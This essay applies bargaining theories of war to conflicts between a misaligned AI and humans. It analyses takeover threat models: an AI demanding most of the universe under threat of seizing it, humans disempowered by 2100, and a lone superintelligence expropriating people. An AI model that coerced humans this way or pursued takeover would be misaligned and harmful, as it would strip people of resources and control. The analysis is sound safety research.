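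The proof holds no matter how the sides would have fought. Powell lets the dispute be any game, however complicated, in which both sides know all the relevant facts. In equilibrium, A prevails with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, and the conflict destroys an expected fraction d_A of the value when A prevails and d_B when B does. The sides' expected payoffs are p_A(1 − d_A) and p_B(1 − d_B). A lottery with the same probabilities and no destruction gives them p_A and p_B, which is more for each. Because both sides know the facts, they agree on these probabilities. Powell extends the conclusion to risk-seeking states and to wars in which striking first is a large advantage.

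Fearon and Powell disagree less than this suggests. Fearon had already mentioned random allocation in 1995, giving the example of Mafia dons who apparently avoided wars among families by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument covers risk-seeking states. Their results differ because Fearon's range contains only outcomes, such as 600 units for A and 400 for B, whereas Powell's also contains procedures for choosing an outcome. With squared values, Fearon's range is empty and Powell's is wide.

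Powell's claim requires fighting to be costly by the agents' own standards, a condition that threshold goals can violate. Suppose that A and B each need 600 units to succeed and have no use for any more. A war that destroys 200 units leaves the winner with 800, which is still enough, so the destruction is not a cost to either agent. At even odds, each side has a 0.5 chance of success in either the war or the draw, so neither has any reason to prefer the draw.

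This exception holds only under narrow conditions. If there is even a small chance that the war destroys more than 400 units, both sides prefer the draw, because what remained would be useless even to the winner. If A needs 900 units, it cannot succeed by fighting, so both sides prefer a draw that gives A a 0.4 chance and B a 0.6 chance.

### The loser of the draw

Even if both sides prefer a procedure beforehand, one of them may not want to accept the result. If A and B toss a coin for 1,000 units and B loses, B has nothing, but a war at the original odds is still worth 0.32 to it. In Clifton's example, two countries draw lots for a holy site. The loser then has no reason to concede unless an earlier commitment holds it to the result.

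Powell acknowledges this and compares the draw to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute save legal fees by going to an arbitrator, and both gain if their chances are about the same as in court. But the arbitration has to be binding. If the losing firm can sue anyway or ignore the ruling, neither gains much from it. For this reason Powell classes indivisibility and risk-seeking as commitment problems, which reduces Fearon's three explanations of war to two.

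When the two floors add up to more than the whole stock, every possible division gives at least one side less than its floor, whether the sides reach it by a coin toss, an arbitrator or a long negotiation. That side will prefer war to the result as long as war remains available on the same terms. Ordinary resource maximizers can settle on 660 and 340 without anyone to enforce it, but two agents with squared values have no stable split. Powell's lottery works for them only if they can bind the loser in advance.

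They also need a random draw that both trust. Clifton's full list of causes of conflict keeps "indivisibility and inability to randomize" separate from the inability to commit because of a theorem by Kalai and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that, in games where everyone knows the relevant facts, agents can reach an efficient outcome if they can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments and can also randomize jointly. Two agents that could keep any promise would still be unable to settle who gets an indivisible prize by lottery if neither believed that the other's coin was fair.

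Taking turns can avoid the problem of the disappointed loser if the prize lasts. Suppose that the 1,000 units are equipment that yields value every year, and that A and B, with squared values and even odds, each hold all of it in alternate years. The side that hands it over gets nothing this year and everything next year. Fighting would be worth 0.32 every year, starting now. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff a year later. Waiting is worth as much as receiving δ/(1 + δ) every year, which exceeds 0.32 when δ is above about 0.47. Fairly impatient agents would therefore keep to the arrangement without an enforcer. Repeated lotteries have the same advantage, since a Mafia family that loses one construction contract can hope to win the next. Turn-taking fails if using the resource consumes it, as burning fuel does, or if whoever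 holds the equipment can use it to win a war.

### Which goals would make an agent prefer the gamble

A resource maximizer is risk-seeking if its value rises faster than its holdings over the amounts in dispute. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the chance of AI aggression depends on how much an AI expects from cooperation compared with a successful or failed attack. For a risk-seeking AI, a modest share is barely better than failure, so it gains little by cooperating.

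Shulman doubts that many AI systems would be like this. Shulman's abstract for a later talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, describes risk aversion over resources as something that very different goals have in common, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Salamon's talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, illustrates this with an AI that wants up to n copies of a particular genome. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, and the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n is as large as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance. Even then it is only risk-neutral, because it would accept a guaranteed 11% of the universe over that chance.

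If n is far larger than the known universe can hold, the AI might care most about a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for experiments. Salamon expects this AI to be fairly risk-averse as well, because the ability to do physics does not grow in proportion to the share of the universe one controls. But if the decisive experiment needed more than half of the available energy, the same goal would create a threshold, and if two AIs had this goal, no split could satisfy both.

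Thresholds could also arise when an agent expects a later war. If A will soon face a third party that it can defeat with 800 units but not with 500, half of the present stock may be nearly useless to A even though its final goal has no threshold. Economies of scale are a less serious problem, because the rivals can sometimes pool their resources and divide the product. If output rises with the square of the units in a factory, a joint factory with 1,000 units makes four times as much as one with 500, so half of its output is twice what either side could make alone. Each side would get the same average return as from the coin toss, without the risk of losing. The rivals would need a factory that could make both products and some assurance that neither would seize it.

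How much humans would have to offer an AI to keep the peace depends greatly on how much the AI values each additional share of the prize. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe. If it values a share by the square of its size, they would have to offer more than about 71%. Forethought proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. In one example, the AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off after a few hundred dollars. This AI would give up a 50% chance of ruling the universe for a 51% chance of being paid about $394.

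An agent that was risk-seeking over every amount would also have trouble keeping anything. If it values its holdings at their square, doubling them makes them worth four times as much, so it would accept a bet with a 30% chance of doubling them and a 70% chance of losing everything. Its chance of winning ten such bets in a row would be about 6 in 1,000,000. An agent with a threshold stops gambling once it has enough, so thresholds are a more plausible reason for two agents to have no acceptable split. Whether thresholds rule out a deal depends on the size of the stock. Two agents that each need 600 units have no acceptable split of 1,000, but an even split of 1,200 gives both everything they want.

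## Why would a side that is almost sure to win offer anything?

Suppose A would win a war 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy 50 of the 1,000 units. The winner would collect 950 units, so A expects 0.99 × 950 = 940.5 from fighting and B expects 0.01 × 950 = 9.5. A prefers peace if B gets less than 59.5 units, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 9.5. That range is 50 units wide, the same as if the sides were evenly matched.

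| A's chance of winning | Least B accepts | Most A concedes | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 475 | 525 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 285 | 335 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 145 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 59.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether AI could end the cycle of war between rising and declining powers, makes the same point: a nearly certain winner still prefers terms that reflect its advantage to a fight. Making an offer is in A's own interest, because if B accepts 20 units, A keeps 980, which is 39.5 more than it expects from war. But A can gain at most 50 units by settling, because that is all the war would destroy.

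In practice, a side that is almost sure to win may also expect to win quickly and with little damage. In that case, the small expected losses, not the high odds of victory, would narrow the bargaining range.

### Who gets the savings

Where the deal falls within the range matters far more to B, the weaker side. B's best deal in the range is worth more than six times its worst, whereas A's best is only about 5% better than its worst. The odds of winning and the destruction from fighting set the ends of the range, but the terms also depend on how the sides bargain.

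The simplest procedure is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which one side names a division and the other can only accept it or fight. If A makes the offer, it gives B 9.5 units, or perhaps slightly more, and keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. If B makes the offer, B keeps the savings.

| Procedure | A's share | B's share | B's part of the 50 units saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the only offer | 990.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
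| Division by the odds of winning | 990 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Equal split of the savings | 965.5 | 34.5 | 25 |
| B makes the only offer | 940.5 | 59.5 | 50 |

Being stronger in war does not automatically let A make the only offer. Suppose the sides take turns making offers, neither can use the units until they agree, and a side that receives an offer can go to war instead of answering it. If war were impossible, two equally patient sides would divide the units almost evenly. A can get more than 500 by fighting, so B has to offer it 940.5. Once B offers slightly more than that, A would do worse by fighting than by accepting, so B keeps nearly 59.5. Game theorists call this the outside option principle. The result reverses if A already holds all the units and can use them during the talks. A then loses nothing by delaying, and B can get no more than the 9.5 it could expect from war.

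*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) compares three general rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. One splits the gains equally. Another, "equal sacrifice", makes each side give up the same amount relative to the best deal it could have hoped for. The third, Nash bargaining, chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over war. For two risk-neutral resource maximizers with nothing to trade, all three rules give B 34.5 units. The rules give different divisions in the paper's model because the two countries trade after they settle, so the value of a share isn't proportional to its size.

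The choice of rule affects how much the sides arm before they negotiate. If B could raise its chance of winning from 0.01 to 0.02, its floor would rise by 9.5 units, and so would its share under an equal split of the savings. B would therefore spend up to 9.5 units on the weapons needed, and A would have a similar reason to buy more. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that rules more sensitive to the war payoffs lead to more arming. If the countries in their model expect war, each puts a quarter of their combined resources into arms, leaving half of the total to fight over. If they expect to settle and the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or an equal split of the savings can support peace without arms, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. These results are for two equally matched countries, so they don't show how much a very weak side would arm.

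### Only losses that the winner minds

The range closes if A is certain to win and loses nothing it values by fighting. A would then accept nothing less than the full 1,000 units, which means B's surrender, and would have no reason to prefer even that to a war.

Both conditions are necessary. In the last row of the first table, a certain winner would still concede up to 50 units to avoid losing 50. Suppose instead that A's chance of winning is 0.99 and fighting costs A nothing but costs B the equivalent of 50 units. A insists on at least 990 units. War is worth 10 − 50 = −40 to B, so B would rather surrender than fight. Any settlement that gives B less than 10 units is better for both than war.

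Higher war losses for B do not raise the most A will concede. Suppose the war in the opening example would also destroy a city that B values at 30 units and A does not value at all. A will still concede at most 59.5 units, but B's war payoff falls from 9.5 to −20.5. Because war is now worse for B, an equal split of the savings gives it 19.5 units instead of 34.5.

A weak side can only improve its terms by putting at risk something the strong side wants. Suppose B holds 200 of the 1,000 units and can wreck 150 of them if A attacks. The war would then destroy 200 units instead of 50. A expects 0.99 × 800 = 792 from fighting, so it will concede up to 208 units instead of 59.5. The least B would accept falls only slightly, from 9.5 to 8. If B could instead retaliate by destroying 150 units that A owns elsewhere, A would concede up to 209.5.

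But B's threat to destroy its 150 units works only if A believes B would carry it out. Once A attacks, B has a 1% chance of keeping the units, so it loses 1.5 units on average by destroying them and gains nothing. An ordinary resource maximizer would not do it. A slightly spiteful B would, because A loses 148.5 units on average. B only has to value each unit A loses at more than 1/99 of a unit of its own. B could also build a device that destroys the units automatically if A attacks, and let A inspect it. The threat works best for a side with almost no chance of winning, because that side gives up the least by destroying its own holdings.

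A weak side can only threaten to destroy what it can reach. That may be a large part of the prize if the two sides are competing for everything on one planet. But if the prize is all the matter in the reachable universe, humans could wreck the whole Earth and still destroy only a tiny fraction of it, unless the loss delayed or prevented the winner's expansion.

### Would a far stronger AI settle with humans?

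In April 2024, two commenters argued over this question under a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. The post links to a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would help it pursue many different goals. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that the same reasoning would lead us to expect large countries to conquer small ones, which they seldom try to do even though they don't share all the same goals. Barnett thinks most social scientists explain this restraint by the cost of war, not by morality. Standard economic models assume that strangers have entirely separate goals, yet they don't predict that war is the normal state of affairs. Barnett cites Fearon's article and says the assumptions of such models are robust to differences in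 power.

The first table shows that Barnett is right that a settlement exists. A much stronger AI with unrelated goals still has a reason to settle as long as war would use up or destroy some of the resources it wants. But the table also shows that humans might get very little from the settlement. Barnett does not claim that they would get a large share. He distinguishes a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well from one of lasting poverty and oppression, and considers the former acceptable and more or less the default. In the opening example, humans would get 0.95% if the AI could dictate the terms.

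Dung replied in the same thread that the milder outcome is more plausible if the AI is likely to compromise. He still found it plausible that a unified and sufficiently powerful agent with no concern for humans would take control of them, perhaps by killing them. The bargaining argument does not rule out humans losing control, because an agent could also gain control if they surrendered.

The other commenter, the computer scientist Wei Dai, doubted that the literature on war deserves so much deference, since researchers still disagree about why wars happen. Dai gave the example of an AI faction that puts its chance of winning at 99% while humans put theirs at 50%. In the running example, the AI would hold out for 940.5 units and humans for 475. These demands total 1,415.5, but only 1,000 units are available, so they fight. Barnett said that this generally made sense. As with the two overconfident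 players in the $100 example, a settlement would still exist. Barnett and Dai's LessWrong thread partly inspired Goldstein's paper, in which Goldstein likewise expects trouble from information failures and commitment problems.

### Better than war, but worse than now

Critics of Barnett's optimism can accept the whole bargaining argument and still object that it compares settlements only with war. Suppose humans hold 900 of the 1,000 units today, and then build an AI that would have a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys 50 units. Every settlement in the bargaining range leaves humans with less than 59.5 units, so they lose more than 840.5 even without a war. Such a settlement may be far better for humans than war, but that doesn't give them a reason to build the AI.

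*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* describes an extreme case in which an AI tells humanity that it could almost certainly take over, but would rather not take the small risk of failing, and asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe. The agenda recommends negotiating and says humans should prefer this deal to a fight. It also says that if a fair deal leaves humans with 0.1%, they have already failed catastrophically at alignment.

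A small share could still be a large amount if AI makes the total much bigger. To match the 900 units they hold now, humans would need the stock to grow about 95-fold if the AI dictated the terms, and about 15-fold if humans got the best deal in the range. Barnett's comfortable future with less than 1% of world income depends on such growth. But an AI might demand its 99% before that growth has happened.

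The weaker side may also need a minimum amount to survive. Suppose humans need 100 units, and anything less is worthless to them. The AI will concede at most 59.5, so humans would rather take their 1% chance in a war, and no division satisfies both sides. A lottery that gave humans the 100 units with a probability between 1% and 59.5% would still be better for both than war, though the loser might refuse to accept the result. If each person needs an equal part of the 100 units, some division is acceptable to both sides without a lottery, but it supports fewer than 60% of the population.

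### Taking instead of trading

Barnett's comparison with countries assumes that an AI would gain about as little from conquest as a country does now. That assumption may be the weakest part of the analogy. Much of a modern country's output comes from the skilled work of its people, which is harder to seize than land, mines or data centers.

Suppose A has a 99% chance of conquering B, whose economy is worth 1,000 units. Of these, 700 depend on the work of B's people, which stops if A invades. A expects only 0.99 × 300 = 297 units from conquest, so it would let B keep as much as 703. Now suppose machines do nearly all the work and only 50 units depend on B's people. With the same chance of winning, A expects 0.99 × 950 = 940.5 units from conquest, so it would let B keep at most 59.5. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more generally that labor-replacing AI reduces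 society's incentives to care about humans.

A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the other can specialize in whatever it is least bad at. But the principle sets no minimum on what the less productive party earns, so that party may not earn enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* concludes that comparative advantage alone won't guarantee that humans flourish. Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also say that continued trade is uncertain and will depend on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods.

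A more optimistic paper, Thompson (2025), uses an economic model to argue that a greedy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not take everything under surprisingly weak conditions. If several such AIs compete, humans can flee from one to another. If only one exists, it benefits from keeping humans productive so that it can keep taxing them. Suppose it can seize 1,000 units at once or take 110 every year, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly payments are worth 110/(1 − 0.9) = 1,100 units today, which is more than it would get by seizing. Thompson argues that even an AI with no long-term stake may trade, because humans can withhold future output if it steals.

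The AI has an incentive to tax or trade with humans only if they produce something it wants. If the AI in the example could collect only 50 units a year, the payments would be worth 500 and it would seize the 1,000 instead. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest while human work is valuable, and the critics mainly worry about what happens once it no longer is.

Another argument does not depend on human work. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI agents legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, argues that AIs with their own property would have reason to protect everyone's. It uses the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it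 all, and Alaska could not stop them. The essay argues that they refrain mainly because a total seizure would make everyone else's property less secure, and investment would collapse.

War can also have a cost that does not depend on the victim's strength, because robbing one side can make other AIs trust property rights less. Suppose A already owns 20,000 units and could take at most 1,000 from B. If the loss of trust lowered the value of A's holdings by 5%, A would lose 1,000 units, as much as it could take from B, even if B offered no resistance.

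The protection disappears if the AIs can rob humans without alarming one another. They might come to respect property rights only among AIs. *The case for AI property rights* expects AIs with very different skills to enter the economy gradually, alongside humans, which would make a sharp line between AIs and humans less natural. It concedes that a single AI able to defeat everyone else would have no reason to spare human property, because there would be no other agent left to alarm. In the essay, the main route to such an AI is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI on existing hardware. The estimated chance of such an explosion is 5–10%.

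The essay's historical evidence is mixed. It cites the Mongols and the conquistadors, who did not take all the property of the people they conquered, and some Indian royal houses, which kept their lands under British rule. But conquerors could tax these populations and use their labor. In the United States, settlers mainly wanted Native Americans' land, and the essay describes the expropriation there as unusually severe. It argues that taking all the land may not have been rational, because breaking treaties with the Cherokees made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. The United States faced these consequences only because it still had other tribes to negotiate with.

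## What if fighting is cheap or keeping the peace is expensive?

The bargaining range is only as wide as the amount a war would destroy. If a war over 1,000 units would destroy 5 of them and A's chance of winning is 0.7, both sides prefer peace only if A's share is between 696.5 and 701.5. Settling saves the two sides only 5 units in total, so spending even a little to keep the peace could use up the savings.

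Peace has expenses that Fearon's proof leaves out. The sides may have to negotiate, inspect each other's holdings and post guards. Suppose this takes a fraction k of the disputed resources, and that a war would make it unnecessary. A and B then have 1 − k to share in peace, while their floors still add up to 1 − d, so the width of the range is:

width = (1 − k) − (1 − d) = d − k

If d is 0.2 and k is 0.05, the range is still 150 units wide. If d is 0.005 and k is 0.01, the floors add up to 995 units and the sides have only 990 to share, so no division satisfies both. It doesn't matter which side pays for the inspectors, because that side can get a larger share to make up for the expense.

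Only expenses that a war would end count towards k. If A also has to guard its units against a third party, it would still need those guards after defeating B, so their cost is not part of k. Rivals whose present holdings fall inside the range can also keep what they have without negotiating, though they may still need guards.

A resource maximizer may lose less by fighting than a country would. People count deaths among the losses of war, but a resource maximizer counts only resources, so when its army is destroyed it loses the material and energy needed to build another. Some contests also leave the prize undamaged. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) gives lobbying and lawsuits as examples, where the only loss is the resources spent on trying to win. Conflict between two AI systems might be similar if one could seize the other's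 computers by hacking them, because the winner would get them in working order. Such a contest could still waste resources. If each side would spend 100 units on it, the bargaining range is again 200 units wide.

### One war or arms forever

Guarding a settlement uses up resources every year, even after the negotiation ends. If guarding the 1,000 units uses up one of them each year, 200 years of peace use up 200 units, as many as a war with d = 0.2. Powell bases a separate explanation of war on this comparison. If peace requires weapons forever and a war would remove the rival, the war may use up fewer resources than the peace.

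Suppose the disputed resources produce 1,000 units of output a year, and A and B together spend 10 of those units each year, starting now, on weapons to deter each other. With a discount factor of 0.99, this spending has a present value of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 units, so armed peace uses up the equivalent of a full year's output. Suppose also that a war would eliminate one side and destroy 500 units of output but do no lasting damage, and that the winner could then stop buying weapons.

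All future output is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.99) = 100,000 units today. Armed peace leaves 99,000 to share, and war leaves 99,500. At even odds, each side expects 49,750 from war but gets 49,500 from an even split under armed peace. Any other split would give one of them less.

Patience makes the problem worse, because patient agents give more weight to the later years of spending on arms.

| Discount factor | Present value of 10 units of arms a year | Compared with a war that destroys 500 units once |
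|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | Peace is cheaper |
| 0.98 | 500 | They cost the same |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | War is cheaper |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | War is cheaper |

Any permanent expense, however small, outweighs any one-off loss, however large, if the discount factor is high enough. But this applies only if the damage from war is temporary. If the war reduced output by 2% forever, the loss would be 20 units a year, twice the yearly expense of the weapons, however patient the agents were. In a dispute over matter and energy, some of the damage would be temporary and some permanent. The winner could rebuild factories, but could not recover the fuel burned in the war or anything that fuel could have powered.

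Powell's own model assumes lasting damage, with war destroying a fraction d of output in every later period. It also allows a side that plans to attack to rearm first, which improves its odds. For very patient sides, at least one prefers war to armed peace when

d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d) × Δ

Here m_A and m_B are the fractions of total resources that A and B spend on arms. Δ is A's chance of winning if A rearms and attacks, minus A's chance if B does. If each side spent 5% of the total on arms and rearming gave no advantage, war would be preferable to peace if it destroyed less than 10% of output. If A would instead win 55% of the time when attacking and 45% of the time when attacked, Δ is 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

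Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States kept paying, so the letter shows only that a leader weighed the option.

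War saves much less on weapons if it is indecisive. In the example with one-off damage, if the war had an even chance of ending in a stalemate with both sides still armed, the expected saving would fall from 1,000 units to 500, which is no more than the war would destroy. Durable weapons also make peace cheaper. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) lets arms accumulate from one period to the next, and in one outcome two equal states build up their arms until neither could gain enough from a sudden one-period increase to make an attack worthwhile. If such a stockpile cost 50 units to build and 1 unit a year to maintain, the present value of its cost at a discount factor of 0.99 would be 150 units, so a war that destroyed 500 would cost more than peace.

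### Containing Iraq

The political scientist Andrew Coe calls this situation "costly peace". *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) applies the idea to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the model, the United States and Iraq divide disputed issues in each period. The United States first decides whether to pay for containment, which in practice meant sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. It then attacks or offers a settlement. If Iraq accepts, it can also try to develop nuclear weapons, which would strengthen its position in later bargaining. Containment makes that effort less likely to succeed and easier to detect, but it costs both sides something in every period.

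Coe assumes that without containment Iraq would secretly pursue the weapons under any deal the United States was willing to offer, and that the United States would rather fight than let Iraq do so freely. Coe also assumes that containment works well enough that the United States can leave Iraq with only what it could expect from war. Under these assumptions, war occurs if containment costs more than war, and otherwise containment continues. In the model, containment also makes war more attractive to the United States, because it raises the American chance of victory and lowers the cost of fighting.

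Coe argues that during the 1990s and early 2000s, containing Iraq became more expensive and the expected cost of war fell, until containment seemed more expensive than war. This comparison combines military spending with humanitarian, diplomatic and political costs that have no common unit. It also depends on what decision-makers expected, and Coe acknowledges that after seeing what the war cost, many more people would prefer tolerating Iraq's program to war. Misinformation probably mattered too, since American intelligence had false reports throughout the 1990s that Iraq's nuclear program was continuing. Coe assumes in his model that both sides know the relevant odds and costs, so the model can't show how much that error contributed to the decision.

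Peace can also be expensive for reasons other than arms. If one side regularly takes part of what the other produces, the other has less reason to produce. Coe argues that this explains the American War of Independence, since Britain had begun to extract wealth from the colonies and the colonists expected it to take more. Outsiders can penalize a peace they dislike. Coe attributes the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91 to international sanctions, which gave Iraqis something to gain by fighting the regime.

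If peace costs more than war, preventing a war can hurt both sides. Suppose armed peace costs A and B a combined 150 units and war would cost them 100. An outside power could deter the war by threatening sanctions that raise its cost to 200, but A and B would together be 50 units worse off than if they had fought without sanctions. Coe therefore warns that raising the cost of war can do harm unless it also makes peace cheaper.

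### Why a longer future can favor war

Arms may take far more than 1% of output. In guns-versus-butter models, each side divides its resources between weapons and goods to consume. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) assumes that two sides who settle share the contested goods in proportion to their weapons. If all output is contested and each side has enough resources to arm as much as it wants, each puts a quarter of their combined resources into weapons. Out of 1,000 units, 500 go into weapons and the sides share the rest. If half of each side's output is secure, the total for weapons falls to 250.

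Over a single year, sides that have already armed do better by settling, because they have paid for the weapons either way and a war would destroy some of the goods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas showed in 2000 that this can change when the dispute continues. As Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarize the argument, an agreement settles only the current dispute, so keeping the peace means arming and negotiating again. One or both sides may therefore prefer to fight now to eliminate or severely weaken the rival.

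This two-year example, which is not from either paper, shows how counting future years can favor fighting. Suppose A and B have each spent 250 units on weapons this year and have 500 units of goods to share. War would destroy a fifth of the goods and leave the winner with all 1,000 units of resources next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, settling in both years is worth 500 + 0.9 × 500 = 950 units to the two sides together. Fighting is worth 400 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,300, because the winner needs no weapons in the second year. A third year would increase the advantage of fighting.

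Sides that expected such a war would spend more than 250 units each, because winning also brings the second year's resources. If fighting destroyed nothing, each would spend 475 units on weapons, leaving 50 units of goods this year and resources worth 900 next year. The total is 950, the same as from two years of settlement, so competition to win the war uses up everything the war would have saved. If the war also destroyed some of the goods, the two sides would end up with less than 950, yet they would still prefer to fight once they had bought the weapons.

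The main result of *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* is that whether rivals settle can depend on when they arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that war does extra damage to the loser's contested goods. If the sides arm before choosing between war and settlement, both prefer to settle. If a side can commit to war before anyone arms, the richer side may want to, because its rival would buy fewer weapons for a war over a damaged prize than for a negotiation over an intact one. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also cite a 2017 model by Chang and Luo in which heavier arming makes war more destructive. The prospect of war therefore discourages arming, and both sides can prefer war.

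### Would disarming restore the range?

In the example with 1% spent on arms, A and B could instead both disarm and stay disarmed. They would then have all 100,000 units to share, compared with 99,500 from war and 99,000 from armed peace. This leaves a bargaining range of 500 units, but neither side can be sure that the other will stay disarmed, so Powell classes the mechanism as a commitment problem.

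Coe accepts that commitment problems and private information lie behind both war and costly peace, but concludes that neither is enough to explain a war, because rivals can often respond with measures that cost less than fighting. An explanation also has to show why those measures were too expensive.

How easily a disarmed peace breaks down depends on what a side could gain by secretly rearming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos study this in a 2021 paper with a one-period model. Both sides choose at the same time how much to arm and whether to attack. Each side keeps its own output if there is peace, while the winner of a war takes all the output that is not secure. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, so even one weapon guarantees victory over an unarmed rival.

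Suppose A and B each produce 500 units and none of the output is secure. If A attacked an unarmed B, A would get everything that survived, or 1,000 × (1 − d), where d is the share of output that war destroys. Peace would give A 500. Disarmed peace is therefore stable only if war would destroy at least half of all output. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, assuming that war destroys secure and insecure output at the same rate.

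| Fraction of output that is secure | Least destruction that protects disarmed peace, outputs of 500 and 500 | Least destruction that protects disarmed peace, outputs of 400 and 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 13% |

Wars that destroy little are therefore the hardest to prevent by disarming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that if war destroys nothing, disarmed peace is impossible however resources are distributed, unless all output is secure. Inequality also makes disarmed peace harder, because the poorer side has less to lose and more to take. A gift from the richer side can sometimes help prevent an attack. For example, if half of output is secure and war would destroy 40% of all output, a side with 400 units would attack a side with 600, but it would prefer peace if the richer side first gave it about 29 units. Even when disarmed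 peace is stable, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack will arm and fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the sides can talk beforehand and agree to choose peace.

Armed peace can be unstable too. A side that is sure of peace and keeps what it has gains nothing from its weapons, so it has a reason to cut them, which tempts its rival to attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite two studies of similar settings in which no fixed levels of arms keep the peace if both sides choose their arms at the same time. They contrast these with Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), where the sides disagree about other issues as well as who owns the resources. Fixed levels of arms can keep the peace in that model, where the sides arm both to deter an attack and to gain leverage in negotiations.

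The table assumes that a side cannot see its rival rearming in time to respond. In an earlier model by Beviá and Corchón, the sides choose between war and peace before they arm, so neither can surprise a defenseless rival. According to Garfinkel and Syropoulos, this order makes disarmed peace possible for a wider range of resource distributions. Coe similarly concludes that if the United States could have monitored Iraq perfectly and at no cost, and responded instantly, the threat of a response would have deterred Iraq from seeking nuclear weapons.

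Real inspections use resources, but they may use less than weapons do. Suppose A and B could replace their 10 units of arms a year with inspections that use 4 units a year and are reliable enough that neither side would risk rearming. At a discount factor of 0.99, the inspections would use 400 units in present value. That would leave the sides 99,600 units to share, 100 more than they expect from war. If the inspections used 6 units a year, the sides would have only 99,400 to share, 100 less than they expect from war.

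Some peace agreements would use up resources even if A and B trusted each other completely. Suppose their factories run on one power plant, and separating them would use up 30 units, while a war would destroy only 5. A and B would then rather fight than separate the factories, but they could still draw lots for the whole site. Such losses leave no bargaining range only if every possible agreement, including drawing lots, would use up more than the war would destroy.

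## Can the advantage of striking first rule out every stable split?

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, without risking return fire, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, because each would take a safe shot if the chance came.

Agents that expect to meet again can often keep agreements without an outside enforcer. Suppose that A gains 100 units once by cheating, but B then stops cooperating, so A loses 20 units in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost cooperation is worth 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 180 units today, so A does better by keeping its word. But this only works if B survives to retaliate, so it can't deter a first strike that destroys B.

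Fearon points out that a longer future does not change how much A must receive to keep the peace. Suppose A and B divide 1,000 units of output every year. A surprise attack would permanently reduce output to 800 units a year and give A a 0.9 chance of holding all of it from then on. The attack is worth 720 units a year to A, so peace must give A at least that much. A's patience does not change this minimum, because it raises the value of peace and the value of victory in the same proportion.

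### How large the advantage has to be

A side has a first-strike advantage if it is more likely to win when it attacks than when its rival does. Let p_f be A's probability of winning if A attacks first, and p_s A's probability of winning if B attacks first. War destroys a fraction d of the resources, as before. A expects p_f(1 − d) from attacking, so it will keep to a split only if its share is at least that large. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when B attacks, so B needs at least (1 − p_s)(1 − d). A stable split exists only if the two demands fit into the whole:

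p_f(1 − d) + (1 − p_s)(1 − d) ≤ 1

Subtracting 1 − d from both sides gives a simpler form:

(p_f − p_s)(1 − d) ≤ d

A stable split can exist only if the extra chance of winning from striking first, multiplied by what the winner would collect, is no greater than what the war would destroy.

Suppose d is 0.2, so conflict leaves 800 of 1,000 units, and A wins 70% of the time if it attacks and 60% of the time if B attacks. A needs at least 0.7 × 800 = 560 units and B needs at least 0.4 × 800 = 320, so any split that gives A between 560 and 680 units is stable. Now suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks but only 45% of the time if B does. A needs 600 units and B needs 440. No split is stable because together they need 1,040 units and only 1,000 exist.

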